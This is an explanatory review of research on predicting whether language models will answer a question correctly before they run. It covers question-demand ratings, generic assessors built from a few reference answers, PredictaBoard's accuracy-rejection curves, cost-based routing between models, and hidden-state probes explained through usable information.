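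The advantage over the fine-tuned model also depends on the subject model. For the nine models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, the ratings' AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.045 to 0.106 higher. For the six reasoning models, the lead was at most 0.044, and for o1 it was only 0.006 (0.710 against 0.704). The researchers suggest that the battery has too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1 and also reason before answering, so the smaller advantage is more relevant to them.

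### Does the rater bring its own judgement of difficulty?

GPT-4o may rate a question highly because the question is hard for GPT-4o itself. Its instructions to reason step by step make this more likely, since it may partly attempt the question before rating it. Language models are trained on similar data and probably have trouble with many of the same questions. The ratings could therefore predict another model's success because they reflect what is hard for GPT-4o, not because they measure separate demands.

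The concern is greatest when GPT-4o is also the subject model, because the ratings then come from the model being predicted. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an in-distribution AUROC of 0.882. But it was also the most predictable for the GloVe forest and the fine-tuned LLaMA, which don't use its ratings. When the researchers replaced the rater with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o was still the most predictable, with an AUROC of 0.876.

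Another possible explanation is how the researchers cleaned the data. They removed about 12 per cent of the questions because two automatic graders had not clearly agreed on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. GPT-4o may therefore have cleaner success labels than the other models.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail on questions where its ratings differed from the human ones. It failed on some such questions, including a physics question about a ball rolling inside a cone, which it rated 4 for calibrating knowns and unknowns and the human raters rated 2. Across the 18 scales, however, the average correlation between such differences and failure was only −0.06. With about 50 questions for each scale, this check could have missed a modest effect.

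Self-rating explains little of the result, but GPT-4o's general judgments of difficulty may account for much of what transfers to unfamiliar questions. As a baseline, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. A forest given only this rating had an AUROC of 0.729 in distribution and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. The demand ratings improve on this considerably in distribution (0.838), but less on new benchmarks (0.747). The single rating also did about as well on new benchmarks as the fine-tuned LLaMA given the full text (0.692).

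The strength of the rater also matters. The researchers repeated the ratings with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as the fine-tuned model.

| AUROC | Ratings by GPT-4o | Ratings by LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.811 | 0.764 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.714 | 0.692 |

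When the rater is the same size as the fine-tuned model, its ratings predict success less well than the fine-tuned model does in distribution and on new tasks, but slightly better on new benchmarks. Part of the advantage of GPT-4o's ratings therefore comes from using a much more capable model to rate the questions.

The choice of scales clearly matters, even with a capable rater. GPT-4o also rated the questions on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort tasks into levels from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, and those ratings gave an in-distribution AUROC of only 0.659. GPT-4o's ratings don't depend on the particular subject model, but they do depend on what language models in general find difficult.

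### Choosing what the assessor should predict

These assessors all predict whether an answer is right or wrong. When the result is a number, developers must also choose what to train the assessor on. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied this choice on twenty problems whose inputs are columns of a table, not text. In their example, a model forecasts each household's energy use, and the user wants to predict the squared error of each forecast. If the assessor is trained on squared errors, which is the obvious choice, a few unpredictable outliers can dominate the training, because an error ten times the average size counts a hundred times as much as an average one.

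The researchers also trained assessors on a logistic error, 2/(1 + e^(−B|e|)) − 1, where e is the forecast's error and B is set so that an error of average size scores 0.5. An error twice that size scores 0.8, and one ten times that size scores almost 1. They then converted these assessors' predictions back into squared errors. The converted predictions were more accurate than those of assessors trained directly on squared errors. Keeping more information in the target, such as whether a forecast was too high or too low, did not generally help.

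It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. A right-or-wrong label gives an assessor nothing finer to predict, but graders often give a more detailed score first. In *General Scales*, for instance, graders scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers then reduced the scores to success or failure. An assessor could instead learn to predict the original score and then convert its prediction to a chance of success.

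## Can an assessor predict a new model from a few test questions?

An assessor can predict fairly well whether a new model will answer correctly if the questions resemble those in the assessor's training data. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessors predicted almost as well from about 100 graded answers as from thousands. They did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, however many graded answers they had.

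Building a specific assessor for every new model takes a lot of work. For the larger of the paper's two collections of questions, it required running the model on 26,270 questions and grading every answer. Companies such as OpenAI retire old versions when they release new ones, so a developer may have to repeat this work several times for the same product.

### Describing a model by its answers

The method uses a fixed set of reference questions as a short entrance exam. The new model's right and wrong answers on this exam serve as its description. The prediction is

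h(g(m), f(p))

where g(m) is the list of model m's success labels on the reference questions, and f(p) and h are the question's features and the classifier, as in a specific assessor. The researchers also fit h in the same way, except that they add up the penalties over every pair of an earlier model and a training question. When a new model comes out, the user runs it on the reference questions, grades those answers, and applies h without retraining. Nobody needs to know the right answer to the question being predicted.

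Suppose there are three reference questions and the new question is about the total cost of some train tickets. The numbers below are invented. Similarity measures how close a reference question's embedding is to the new question's.

| Reference question | Similarity to new question | Model A's label | Model B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Cause and effect | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
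| Position of objects | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of similarity × label | | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If the classifier has learned the formula 1/(1 + e^−(2s − 1)), where s is the sum in the last row, it gives model A a 0.77 chance of success and model B a 0.50 chance. Both models got two reference questions right, but model A's were more relevant. A real classifier would learn a separate weight for each reference question.

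A logistic regression given the labels and similarities separately would add one number for the model to another for the question. It could predict that model A is better overall, but it would rank the questions in the same order for every model. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also tried giving it the labels multiplied by the similarities. Their other classifier, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and can combine a label with a similarity without being given their product.

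### The models and questions

The researchers used 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a public set of evaluation results from Stanford, with results for 30 models. These questions cover subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers also assembled KindsOfReasoning, which has 37,529 questions from 22 existing datasets, and ran 14 OpenAI models on it. Simple arithmetic makes up 40 per cent of this collection.

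The test models were chosen to differ from the training models. For HELM-Lite, the test models were four versions of Anthropic's Claude and four of Meta's Llama, while the 18 training models came from other companies. For KindsOfReasoning, the classifier was trained on eight older OpenAI models and tested on four versions of GPT-4. The remaining models were used to choose the settings. This is a hard test, partly because eight training models provide only eight different descriptions. The classifier can learn from 168,128 model-question pairs, but they contain very little evidence about how the descriptions relate to success.

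The researchers compared the generic assessor with a specific assessor trained on the new model's answers to all the training questions, and with two simpler baselines. The "reference only" baseline trains only on the new model's answers to the 100 or so reference questions. The "all train data" baseline trains on the earlier models' results, pooled as if they came from one model, without any results from the new model.

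They also used specific assessors to compare four kinds of question features: OpenAI embeddings, averaged word vectors from two older methods (Word2Vec and FastText), and word frequencies (1-grams). The OpenAI embeddings usually predicted best in distribution. OpenAI trained its embedding model so that vectors remain usable when their ends are cut off. The assessors stopped improving at 1,024 of the 3,072 numbers, so the generic assessors used only the first 1,024. The generic assessors did better more often with a question's similarity to each reference question than with its embedding.

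### How few answers are enough?

On in-distribution data, the specific assessor always had a higher AUROC than the generic one, but the gap was generally small. The generic assessor almost always matched or beat both baselines, so the earlier models' results and the new model's reference answers were both useful.

The comparison with 26,270 answers overstates the saving. Specific assessors for KindsOfReasoning had almost the same in-distribution AUROC when trained on 3,000 questions as when trained on about 21,000. A fairer comparison is 100 answers against 3,000, which is still a thirtyfold reduction.

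Even 100 questions may be more than necessary. The researchers chose that number because accuracy stopped improving at around 100, but in one experiment, accuracy on the validation data peaked at roughly 30. This could be because there were only eight training models, and a handful of answers is enough to tell them apart.

The choice of questions also made little difference. Randomly chosen questions did about as well as those selected by six methods meant to find informative ones, such as sorting questions into clusters and taking the most central question from each.

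Later studies with many more models also needed only a few answers from each new one. Several of them are about routing, or choosing the best model for each question. An assessor can serve as a router by estimating each model's chance of success, but *PredictaBoard* points out that many routers choose a model without estimating those chances.

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum et al., 2025) sorts questions into clusters by their embeddings and describes each new model by its error rate in each cluster. If a model gets three of ten graded questions in a cluster wrong, its predicted chance of success is 0.7 for every question in that cluster. On a dataset with 112 models, a third of them new to the router, the method did almost as well as a router trained on results from all of them. But it can't distinguish between questions in the same cluster, so it is little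 help in predicting which questions in a narrow subject a model will get wrong.

A finer method comes from Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, who used the same dataset. They represent each model by a vector M and each question by a vector Q, and predict success with

P = σ(M·Q/‖Q‖ − ‖Q‖)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and ‖Q‖ is the length of Q. The direction of Q reflects what the question is about, and its length reflects how hard it is. A model does well on questions whose direction matches its own vector, unless they are too hard. Adding a new model only requires fitting M, with everything else fixed.

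The researchers tested this on ten withheld models, using two different text encoders to produce the question vectors. With 1 per cent of a new model's training answers, the method correctly predicted success or failure 71.0 or 72.3 per cent of the time, depending on the encoder. With all the answers, it reached 74.3 or 73.8 per cent. The method therefore learns most of what it can about a model from a few answers. However, a baseline that made the same guess for every model and question in a benchmark was right 71.1 per cent of the time over the full set of models. Even with all the answers, the method was only about three percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

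Knowing a model's origins can also help. Many open models are modified or merged versions of earlier ones, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) uses these relationships to predict results for 2,934 models. Its method learns a vector for each model and each question, and adds a penalty when related models have very different vectors. With as few as ten graded answers per model, its predictions correlated with actual results nearly as well as those of fully evaluated baselines. *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) estimates a new model's result on an untested question by averaging the model's results on the three most similar tested questions. If those questions aren't similar enough, it uses the results of similar models.

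Both methods can use other models' graded answers to the question being predicted. This works for completing a benchmark, but a question a user has just typed has no graded answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessor needs only the text of such a question.

A router can add a new model without testing it. *RouteProfile* (2026) describes a model using only public information and tests this by adding a Mistral model to an already trained router.

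### Unfamiliar kinds of question

For the out-of-distribution tests, Pacchiardi and colleagues withheld whole groups of datasets from training. The table shows whether at least one of the two simpler baselines had a higher AUROC than the generic assessor.

| Collection | Test questions | Number | Did a simpler baseline win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | Random sample | 11,259 | Almost never |
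| KindsOfReasoning | Arithmetic | 14,943 | No |
| KindsOfReasoning | Causal reasoning | 11,648 | Yes |
| KindsOfReasoning | Logical, spatial, analogical and similar reasoning | 10,938 | Yes |
| KindsOfReasoning | World knowledge and common sense | 8,481 | No |
| HELM-Lite | Random sample | 1,285 | Almost never |
| HELM-Lite | Mathematics | 1,312 | Yes |
| HELM-Lite | Law | 1,557 | No |
| HELM-Lite | Common sense, medicine and other exam subjects | 1,416 | Yes |

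AUROC was generally lower than on the random samples, and on some groups even the specific assessor did poorly. The assessors did best on arithmetic and on HELM-Lite's group of common sense, medicine and other exam subjects. But on arithmetic, a version of the generic assessor with randomly chosen reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4, worse than guessing. The finding that random reference questions are good enough is therefore much more reliable for familiar questions.

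The assessors probably learned patterns that held only for the training questions. The "reference only" baseline sometimes beat the specific assessor on unfamiliar questions, although it had only a small fraction of the tested model's answers. OpenAI embeddings also lost their advantage on these questions and often did worse than the much older Word2Vec vectors. The researchers had chosen every setting using questions like those in training, which favours methods that fit such questions closely.

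In a later study, *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) found a similar drop when they trained predictors on one of 11 task types and tested them on another. The predictors ranked questions well for a given model within a type, but the AUROC between types was much closer to 0.5. That figure was the 90th percentile across models, so most models scored even lower. Predictions of which models would do best on a given question transferred better, presumably because strong models tend to be strong at most things.

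*Beyond Scores* (2026) reports better transfer between three mathematics benchmarks. It estimates 41 models' abilities from one set of questions and predicts whether they will answer those in another set correctly, using labels for the abilities each question needs. All of its settings beat the baselines, which had AUROCs of about 0.50 because they could not distinguish between the new questions. The test is also easier than transfer from common sense to arithmetic because the three benchmarks cover the same subject.

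### Poor features or unpredictable models?

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak results. The embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard for a model, or language models may be inherently hard to predict because their answers are partly random. In their conclusion, they favour the second explanation and describe the models as having "low inner predictability".

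The experiment gives little support to that conclusion. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, which leaves only a little randomness in their answers. More importantly, randomness would limit an assessor on familiar questions too, but the assessors did better on the random samples, which drew on the same datasets and the same models' answers. Withholding a dataset from an assessor's training doesn't make the models' answers to it any more random.

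Part of the drop may come from the test itself. A random sample mixes easy and hard datasets, which raises the AUROC, as the variety of tasks in BIG-bench does. This effect is weaker in a test set with only one kind of question.

Two papers provide better evidence that the features are at fault. The demand ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* transferred to new benchmarks better than word vectors did. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the features more directly by changing them while keeping the questions, models and routing rules fixed. One rule picks the model that did best on the 100 training questions most similar to the new question. The score is the accuracy of the chosen models minus a penalty for their cost, averaged over 13 sizes of penalty.

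| Score on withheld benchmarks | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 neighbours, text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| 100 neighbours, hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

Looking up similar questions by their text embeddings was no better than sending every question to one model. The researchers then replaced each embedding with a hidden state from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, taken after it had read the question. This improved all seven routing rules they tested on SPROUT and six of the seven on RouterBench.

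They also found why the text embeddings failed. When they withheld a question's benchmark from RouterBench, an average of 78 per cent of the question's 100 nearest neighbours came from a single other benchmark, which was rarely the one whose results best predicted the differences between models. For instance, an embedding might place a medical calculation near other medical questions when arithmetic problems would better predict which models answer it correctly.

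These scores measure how well a router chooses between models. A question that every model fails makes no difference to that choice, but an assessor still has to predict the failure. The study therefore shows that better features help on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show how much they would raise an assessor's AUROC.

An embedding can contain the relevant information and still provide poor features. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained routers on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and tested them on benchmark questions. Clusters based on seven yes/no attributes of difficulty gave a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and cost than clusters based on the full embedding (0.545 against 0.529 on their measure). They calculated the attributes from the embedding itself, so the attributes could not add information and probably helped by leaving out details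 that don't transfer.

A third possible cause is gaps in the training questions, which also limited the demand ratings. When Yao and colleagues withheld one benchmark at a time from training, accuracy fell only slightly for MathQA and LogiQA, whose question vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the rest of the data. It fell more for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge that had less in common with the other benchmarks.

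Two experiments on the same withheld questions would help separate these explanations. The first is to ask the subject model each question many times, which would show how much its answers vary and so the best AUROC any assessor could reach. If the model had a 0.6 chance of success on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, even an assessor that knew these probabilities would reach only 0.60, and the model really would be hard to predict.

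If that limit were high, the researchers could add similar questions to the training set and test the assessor again on the same withheld questions. A large improvement would suggest that the training questions had gaps. If the AUROC stayed low, the features would more likely be the problem, and replacing only the features would test this.

A model could also always fail one wording of a question and always pass another with the same meaning. Repeated runs of the same wording would make such a model look perfectly predictable, so researchers would also need to test reworded questions.

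## How many questions can be accepted on an assessor's word?

On familiar exam questions, the best assessors in the PredictaBoard benchmark let a user accept 85 per cent of the questions if up to one in five of the accepted answers may be wrong, but only 5 per cent if the limit is one in twenty. On an unfamiliar kind of question, they let the user accept 50 per cent at the looser limit and none at the stricter one. How much error a user should tolerate depends on how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong one harms.

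### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a right answer is worth v to the user, a wrong answer does damage L, and running the subject model costs c. If the chance of a right answer is p, running the model has an expected gain of

pv − (1 − p)L − c

Rejecting the question gains nothing, so the user should run the model only if this expression is above zero. Solving for p gives

p > (L + c)/(v + L)

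With v = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 4.1/5 = 0.82. If wrong answers did no damage (L = 0), the threshold would be 0.1. The 1 per cent threshold that Zhou and colleagues used for GPT-3 would therefore suit a user who doesn't mind wrong answers and pays very little to run the model.

Rejected questions often go to a person. If that person is always right and charges 0.5, each rejected question yields a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Running the model is then worthwhile only if its expected gain is above 0.5 rather than above zero, which raises the threshold to 0.92.

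Good ranking isn't enough, because the rule compares the assessor's score with a fixed number. If the assessor gives 0.9 to questions that the subject model gets right only 75 per cent of the time, the user runs the model on all of them and loses an average of 0.35 per question. Good calibration isn't enough either, because an assessor could be calibrated by giving every question the model's average success rate of 0.75. The user would then reject every question, including those with a 0.9 chance of success, which are worth an average of 0.4 each.

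A user with enough graded answers can correct an assessor's scores, but the correction may not hold for other kinds of question. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics problems in English and tested them on the same kind of problems in nine other languages. For the small language model Qwen3-4B, the English probe's AUROC was 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language, but its calibration error was four times as high (0.125 against 0.031).

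The researchers then used English-trained probes to choose between eight model configurations for each problem. The chosen models succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time. Rescaling each configuration's scores, without changing the order of the problems, raised this to 85.0 per cent, slightly below the 85.9 per cent achieved by always using the best configuration. The saving relative to that baseline fell from 33.7 to 10.8 per cent, so with the original scores too many problems had gone to cheap models. Training the probes on all ten languages, with the same number of prompts, raised the success rate to 86.6 per cent, with a saving of 13.0 per cent.

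### The accuracy-rejection curve

A benchmark can't account for what a right answer is worth to each user, so PredictaBoard measures how many questions a user can accept at a given error rate. It rejects the test questions with the lowest assessor scores first and plots an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the subject model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected.

Suppose an assessor ranks ten questions from highest score to lowest, and the subject model's success labels in that order are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

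| Questions accepted | Label of the last one | Accuracy on accepted questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 60% |

The predictably valid region, or PVR, is the largest share of questions that a user can accept while keeping accuracy at or above a chosen level. PredictaBoard calls the PVR at 20 per cent error tolerance the 0.8 PVR. The user can accept seven of the ten questions at that tolerance, and four at 10 per cent.

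Wrong answers near the top of the ranking matter most at strict tolerances. If the wrong answer in fifth place had the highest score instead, the user could still accept seven questions at 20 per cent tolerance but none at 10 per cent. A single wrong answer has this effect only because the example is small, but the same happens in a large test if wrong answers are common among the highest scores.

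The PVR doesn't show how many questions a user should accept. For the user with v = 1, L = 4 and c = 0.1, accepting seven questions gains 6 − 4 − 0.7 = 1.3, while accepting four gains 4 − 0.4 = 3.6. Questions five to seven add two right answers and one wrong one, which is a net loss because a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The error tolerance still allows them because it applies to the average over all accepted questions, and the first four answers were all right. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered cost-based measures but left them out of PredictaBoard because every application would need its own costs.

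### The PredictaBoard results

The researchers used MMLU-Pro questions to train 12 assessors for each of 41 language models, which makes 492 pairs of model and assessor. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning a question into numbers (OpenAI embeddings, Word2Vec, FastText or word frequencies) with one of three classifiers (XGBoost or one of two versions of logistic regression). The table shows the largest share of questions that a user could accept with any single pair.

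| Error tolerance | Held-out MMLU-Pro | Best pair | BIG-Bench Hard | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | GPT-4o (May 2024), OpenAI embeddings | 49.5% | Calme-2.1, FastText |
| 10% | 22.2% | GPT-4o (August 2024), OpenAI embeddings | 4.0% | Calme-2.1, FastText |
| 5% | 5.1% | GPT-4o (August 2024), OpenAI embeddings | 0% | None |

Calme-2.1 is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. All the winning assessors used logistic regression, but the figures in each column came from more than one pair. The pair that accepted 84.8 per cent of questions at 20 per cent tolerance accepted 19.2 per cent at 10 per cent tolerance and none at 5 per cent.

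The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o was already close to the required accuracy. The August version answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest of the 41 models. With one of its assessors, a user could accept 81 per cent of the questions at 20 per cent tolerance. That assessor was rather crude, since GPT-4o would have correctly answered about half of the questions it rejected.

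A perfect assessor would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until it reached the error tolerance. For a model with accuracy a and a tolerance of t, it would accept a/(1 − t) of the questions, up to a maximum of 1. With a = 0.75, that is 94 per cent at 20 per cent tolerance, 83 per cent at 10 per cent and 79 per cent at 5 per cent. The real assessors were fairly close to perfect at 20 per cent tolerance but very far from it at 10 and 5 per cent.

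Even these weak results come from the best pairs. Most of the 492 pairs ranked MMLU-Pro questions about as well as chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The researchers also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these were not competitive. The forest in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* had a much higher AUROC, but this is partly because the questions in its 20 benchmarks varied more than those in a single exam. It's therefore unclear how many MMLU-Pro questions it would accept.

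The fall from 85 to 50 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar questions, because PredictaBoard has no GPT-4o results on that benchmark. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is among the top pairs on both tests, and at 20 per cent tolerance its listed assessors accepted 23 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions and at most 11 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard ones. But the embeddings differed between the two tests, and the model's accuracy may have too. A difference in accuracy would change the PVR even if the assessor were equally good.

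All the PVR figures are also somewhat optimistic, since they use the test answers to find the cut-off, whereas a real user has to choose it beforehand. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) tested the effect of choosing in advance with a router based on hidden states. They picked the cheapest setting that reached an accuracy target on one set of questions, then applied it to new questions from the same datasets. On six datasets, the router missed its target by 2.2 to 5.3 percentage points. A miss of that size matters little to someone who can accept 20 per cent wrong answers, but it could double the error rate for someone who wants 5 per cent.

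### What assessors and probes require

PredictaBoard lets assessors use the subject model's hidden states but not its answer. The hidden states are available before the model writes anything, so the user can still reject the question.

The benchmark's own 492 pairs use neither. Leaving out hidden states let the researchers train assessors the same way for every model, whatever its architecture, and include GPT-4o, whose internal workings OpenAI does not publish. They encourage others to try hidden states.

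A probe can also use the hidden states of a different language model that processes the same question. This external probe doesn't need the subject model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Requirement | Assessor using the question's text | Probe on the subject model | Probe on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers from the subject model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject model's weights | No | Yes | No |
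| Processing before the decision | Text features or a text embedding | Subject model processes the question | Other model processes the question |

Reading a question is usually much cheaper than answering it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses prices of $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 5,000-token answer costs about $0.0015, about 1 per cent of it for reading the question. Rejecting the question after the model has read it therefore saves nearly all the money. The saving is smaller for a long document with a one-word answer, so an assessor that doesn't run the subject model at all has a real advantage there.

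An external probe can also be fast and cheap. Milios and Pal used a model with 4 billion parameters, which took 19 to 28 milliseconds to read a question on one graphics processor. Reading 1,000 programming problems cost about 1.5 cents, compared with 13 cents for answers from their cheapest subject model and $3.73 for answers from the most expensive. An assessor based on a text embedding also has to run a neural network, so it isn't necessarily faster. The text-based router in *Switchcraft* (2026), which chooses models for software agents that call tools, has a limit of 20 milliseconds per decision.

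The main practical difference is therefore access, because someone who can use a model only through a company's website can train an assessor or an external probe but can't read the model's own hidden states.

### Choosing between several models

A user with several language models can send each question to the one with the highest expected gain. The expected gain of running a model is (v + L)p − L − c, and L is the same for every model, so the best choice has the largest value of

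(v + L)p − c

Milios and Pal use this rule, writing V for v + L. If v + L = 5, a model that costs 0.3 more is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.06. If every model has an expected gain below zero, the user should reject the question. Milios and Pal leave out this option and always run one model.

*Switchcraft* does include rejection. It predicts each model's chance of success from the text, then estimates the chance that all of them would fail. If that chance exceeds one threshold, it runs none of them. Otherwise, it picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success exceeds a second threshold.

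*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, provides the best direct comparison of routing by text and by hidden states. It tested both on the same questions, using the hidden states of open models to predict the performance of other models, including closed ones. There were two pools of models to choose from. One had 11 large models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other had nine models of very different sizes, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

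| Pool and router | Accuracy compared with the best single model | Saving compared with the most expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 large models, text embedding | +8.3 points | 69.5% |
| 11 large models, hidden states | +10.9 points | 74.3% |
| Nine mixed models, text embedding | +1.1 points | 16.4% |
| Nine mixed models, hidden states | +1.2 points | 29.3% |

The text router here is the strongest of the five the researchers list. Reading the questions with another model added 0.76 per cent to the cost of the hidden-state router in the larger pool, so it hardly affects the comparison.

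In the pool of large models, the text router achieved about three quarters of the accuracy gain of the hidden-state router. The size of the gain depended more on the pool than on the router. The best of the 11 large models was right only 65.4 per cent of the time, and different models often succeeded on different questions. In the mixed pool, the best model was right 82.2 per cent of the time, and on more than half of the questions all nine models were right, so choosing between them makes no difference to accuracy on those questions, though it can still save money.

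The mixed pool also shows how much calibration matters. Two routers used the same text embedding and had almost the same average AUROC, 0.807 and 0.802, but their Brier scores were 0.135 and 0.216. The first router beat the best single model by 1.1 points, and the second fell 5.9 points short of it. A router compares different models' scores on the same question, which AUROC doesn't test because it is computed for each model separately. If one model's scores are all too high, the router will choose it too often, even though that model's AUROC doesn't change. The two routers also differed in design, so calibration may not explain the whole gap.

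Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router from probes on each model's hidden states. It chose between two small models and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium or high reasoning effort, and each option took a majority vote over five answers. On 5,000 mathematics problems, always using high effort gave 92.0 per cent accuracy for $40.00. The router reached 92.1 per cent for $12.56, including the cost of having every model read every question. A router that used text embeddings reached 92.0 per cent but cost $38.60, because it sent 94 per cent of the problems to the high-effort option.

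That saving of almost 70 per cent is relative to a poor alternative. Always using medium effort gave 91.4 per cent accuracy for $11.78, so a user who already knew this would gain only 0.7 points from the router, at a slightly higher cost. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, one small model used alone was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper. In a simpler test on the harder problems, the researchers sent a problem to medium effort only if a small model's predicted chance of success was below 0.6. This matched the accuracy of always using medium effort at 17 per cent lower cost.

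The calculations so far assume that the running cost c is known, but for models that reason at length, it varies a lot between questions. On a set of programming problems, Milios and Pal found that the same model's 90th-percentile answer length was 11 to 121 times its 10th-percentile length. In the earlier example, raising c from 0.1 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.82 to 1, so a question with ten times the running cost wouldn't be worth running even if success were certain.

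They therefore trained two sets of probes on the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states, one to predict success and the other to predict answer length. On eight of nine datasets, predicting the length saved 9 to 33 per cent at the same accuracy, compared with assuming the model's median length for every answer. They also built a text router on an embedding model of the same size. This comparison is fairer than NVIDIA's because neither router can draw on a larger model. On four datasets, the hidden-state router spent 7 to 19 per cent less than the text router at the same accuracy.

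Their router was better at saving money than at improving accuracy. Even when cost was left out of the routing decision, it was slightly less accurate than the best single model on seven of the nine datasets.

Routers, like the assessors in PredictaBoard, do worse on unfamiliar questions. Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-level questions, from the training data and tested their routers on it. Accuracy fell from 44.3 to 32.9 per cent with hidden states and from 42.9 to 30.9 per cent with the text embedding. The routers using hidden states remained slightly more accurate, but they were no less dependent on having seen similar questions.

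## Why might a model's hidden states predict its success better than the question does?

Routers that used hidden states mostly did better than routers that used the text of the question. This is puzzling because, if a language model has fixed weights and always picks its most likely next token, the prompt alone determines its hidden states, its answer and whether that answer is right. The hidden states therefore can't contain any information about success that the full prompt lacks.

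Information theorists call this rule the data processing inequality. If X is the prompt, t(X) is any calculation on it and Y is the success label, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A hidden state is the result of such a calculation, so at best it ties with the prompt.

Hidden states may predict success better partly because most assessors use word counts or embeddings, which leave out some of the information in the prompt. Some assessors, such as fine-tuned language models, do take the full prompt as input. Hidden states could still have an advantage over them, because information in a text can be hard to extract.

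### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the ordinary mathematical sense, these messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decrypted ones, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. In practice, they are useless until someone decrypts them.

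The researchers' definition of usable information starts with a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor f sees x and gives a probability f[x](y) to the result y that actually occurs. Its penalty is −log f[x](y). With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

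I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information measures how much information about an outcome the predictors in a set V can extract from an input. A calculation on the input can increase it, as decrypting a message does, unless V contains every possible predictor, in which case V-information equals mutual information. A language model applies billions of parameters to a question before it starts to answer, and a small classifier can use the resulting hidden states without repeating that work.

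The amount of training data also matters, because training has to find a good predictor in V from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. For typical families of predictors, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for more complex families. A large language model fine-tuned as an assessor could in principle learn to imitate the subject model's calculations, but a few thousand success labels are unlikely to teach it that. A simple probe needs much less data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust predictions on trivia questions from as few as 160 examples, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

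Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and accuracy improved with depth until it levelled off around the middle of the model. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the model as a whole gains no information, but the information becomes easier for a probe to use. Some of the improvement occurs because the probe reads only the last token's vector, which in the first layers has had few steps in which to take in information from the rest of the question.

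### How much could an internal signal add?

Suppose an assessor's embeddings sort questions into two equal groups. The subject model answers 80 per cent of the easier group correctly and 40 per cent of the harder group. Two thirds of all successes are in the easier group, and three quarters of all failures are in the harder one. If one success and one failure are chosen at random, the probability that the success is in the easier group and the failure is in the harder group is 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5. The probability that both are in the same group is 5/12, and these ties count as half in the AUROC. The best AUROC from the group alone is therefore 0.5 + 5/24, or about 0.708.

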